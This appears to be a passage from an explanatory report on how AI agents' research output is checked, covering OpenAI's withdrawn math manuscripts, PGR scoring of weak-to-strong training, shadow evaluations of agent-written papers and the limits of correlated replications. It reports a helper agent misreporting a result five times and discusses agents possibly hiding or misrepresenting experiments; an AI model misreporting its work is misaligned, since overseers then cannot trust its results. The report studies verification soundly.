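OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors, and the first errors surfaced within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Anyone who had counted the three manuscripts as separate evidence would have lost all of it at once.

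OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, some only to clarify an assumption or correct a citation. It is unclear who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Seventeen changes to 722 manuscripts in a day aren't enough to estimate an error rate, because nobody could have read them all by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to have errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant and that only one had a formal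 verification.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help people judge how good the model is, but they don't need it to judge the proofs. A correct proof is correct even if the model failed on 3,600 other problems. To judge the best of 4,000 experiments, however, people would need to know about the rest, because chance alone could have produced an impressive score.

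A Lean proof may also fail to verify the paper that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. The team points to an estimate in Lemma 8.6 that is stronger in the paper than in the code, so the kernel never checked the version that people read. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician can probably rely on the theorem, but not on every step of the published explanation.

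Without Lean, experts have to do the checking. OpenAI's model used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. First Proof plans to hire mathematicians as anonymous reviewers because its team found the answers so difficult to check. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

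In a second case, agents did alignment research and a program scored their work. Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents search in parallel for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include the project in their survey of automatically scored research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and note that the agents did better than a limited human baseline.

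Researchers on this problem use a metric called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (W − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's score, W is the strong model's score after the weak model has supervised its training, and c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If w is 60, W is 75 and c is 80, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

A program can calculate the PGR after every run, so checking takes only computer time. But a silent bug in any of the three measurements changes the result. If a fault in the comparison run lowers c from 80 to 76, the PGR rises to 15/16, or 0.94, even though the agents' method has not improved. The people running the project can reduce this risk by measuring w and c themselves and keeping the test labels secret.

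Researchers would still have to ask whether the metric measures the right thing. They can calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) only when they know the correct answers, but the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing their own metrics. A flaw in one of those metrics would affect all the research that uses it.

No program can score an answer to an open research question, so Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who had already spent months on the same question to grade an AI agent's work, a procedure they call a shadow evaluation. The researchers had written two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was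 built to handle. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and further computing for experiments.

One agent's paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other's scored 1. The agents had no serious trouble with the engineering, repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a more attractive result. A helper agent misreported a result five times, and the main agent noticed every time. This is encouraging for the idea of AI auditors, but five cases are few and the main agent had instructions to double-check.

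The worst faults were in the reasoning. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that "a huge leap". The agent had supplied code to reproduce its results, but reproducing them and tracing every number would not have made the conclusion any better supported.

The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work. But the objection appeared among many minor ones, and the agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. So an AI reviewer can find a fault without the research improving.

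The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues say the project's leaders were already sceptical about runaway AI progress, and have released the reviews so that others can judge.

| | Mathematics manuscripts | Weak-to-strong training | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents produced | 722 manuscripts | Training methods | Two papers |
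| Who or what checked it | Lean's kernel for about 42% of main results, readers for the rest | A scoring program | Authors of unpublished papers on the same questions |
| Result | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within about a day | Better than a limited human comparison | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |
| Cost of checking | Computer time and a reading of the statement with Lean, long expert work without it | Computer time | Days of expert work |
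| Main remaining doubt | Whether the Lean statements and the papers match | Whether the score predicts success when nobody knows the answers | Whether two papers are typical |

### Two replications with the same blind spot

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, and saw nearly all the same failures. This is only one run, but it suggests that a second opinion may not be independent just because it comes from another company's model. If it isn't independent, a successful replication by that model should add less to a reader's confidence in the result.

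Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results, of which 30 percent are flawed. Other agents try to replicate each of them with new code. A sound result passes a replication 95 percent of the time, and a flawed one slips through 20 percent of the time. The company keeps only the results that pass every replication:

| | Sound results left | Flawed results left | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any replication | 700 | 300 | 30% |
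| After one replication | 665 | 60 | 8.3% |
| After two independent replications | 632 | 12 | 1.9% |
| After two, if the second misses 80% of what the first missed | 632 | 48 | 7.1% |

The first replication is very useful in any case. A second, independent replication removes 48 of the 60 remaining flawed results. If the second agent shares most of the first agent's blind spots, it removes only 12, and it also rejects 33 sound results by chance.

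In general, if the second replication misses a fraction m of the flaws that the first one missed, then:

flawed share = 60m / (632 + 60m)

At m = 0.95, the second replication leaves the share of flawed results at 8.3 percent. A reader who sees "replicated twice" and assumes the replications were independent would expect 1.9 percent of such results to be flawed, but the true figure could be more than four times as high.

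Researchers could plant flaws in experiments to estimate m, the share of flaws missed by one agent that a second agent also misses. They might give two agents 100 of these experiments to replicate and count the flaws that each one misses. If the first agent misses 20 and the second misses 16 of those same 20, m is 0.8. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate could be too low, but it would be better than assuming that the agents miss flaws independently.

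People can also try to reduce m. The second agent should write its own code from the original question and use new data if possible. It should not know what the first agent found, much as in blind analysis. A person could write the part most likely to go wrong, such as the code that splits the data. Even then, independence is hard to guarantee. For example, two separately written proof checkers once accepted the same false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

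### What each check is worth

Experts can't grade everything agents produce. If grading a paper takes three days, grading 1,000 would take one person about 13 working years. It makes more sense to run quick checks on every paper and save the experts for results that somebody plans to rely on. The experts should also grade a random sample of the papers that passed, to find out what the quick checks miss.

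In the table below, "fresh held-out data" means new test cases that neither the agent nor its model has seen, and whose labels someone else holds. Such data can expose a leak that a code review missed. But if the agent sees its score and tries again, it begins to fit the new cases too, so they are no longer fresh.

| Check | What it certifies | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
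| Kernel | The proof establishes the formal statement from the listed axioms, unless the kernel has a bug | Whether the statement says what its author meant, and whether the accompanying paper gives the same proof | Usually little computer time, but somebody has to write the formal proof and read the statement |
| Provenance check | A reported number probably came from the stated experiment | Whether the experiment was sound, and where the many uncertified numbers came from | Little computer time if the agent saved labelled results, plus a person's time for uncertified numbers |
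| Rerun | The code and data give the reported result, and with new seeds, the result was not just luck | Any bug in the code or error in the data | About as much computing as the original experiment, for each seed |
| Independent replication | The result does not depend on one program, and with new data, not on one dataset | Mistakes that both teams or agents make, and whether the experiment measures the right thing | New code and computing, and sometimes new data |
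| Fresh held-out data | The model performs as measured on new cases of the same kind | Why it works, whether the baseline had a fair chance, and how it will do on other kinds of data | Collecting and labelling new cases, and keeping them secret |
| Expert grading | People who know the subject find the methods reasonable and the conclusion supported | Silent bugs that the experts don't look for, and mistakes that experts share | Days of scarce expert time per paper |
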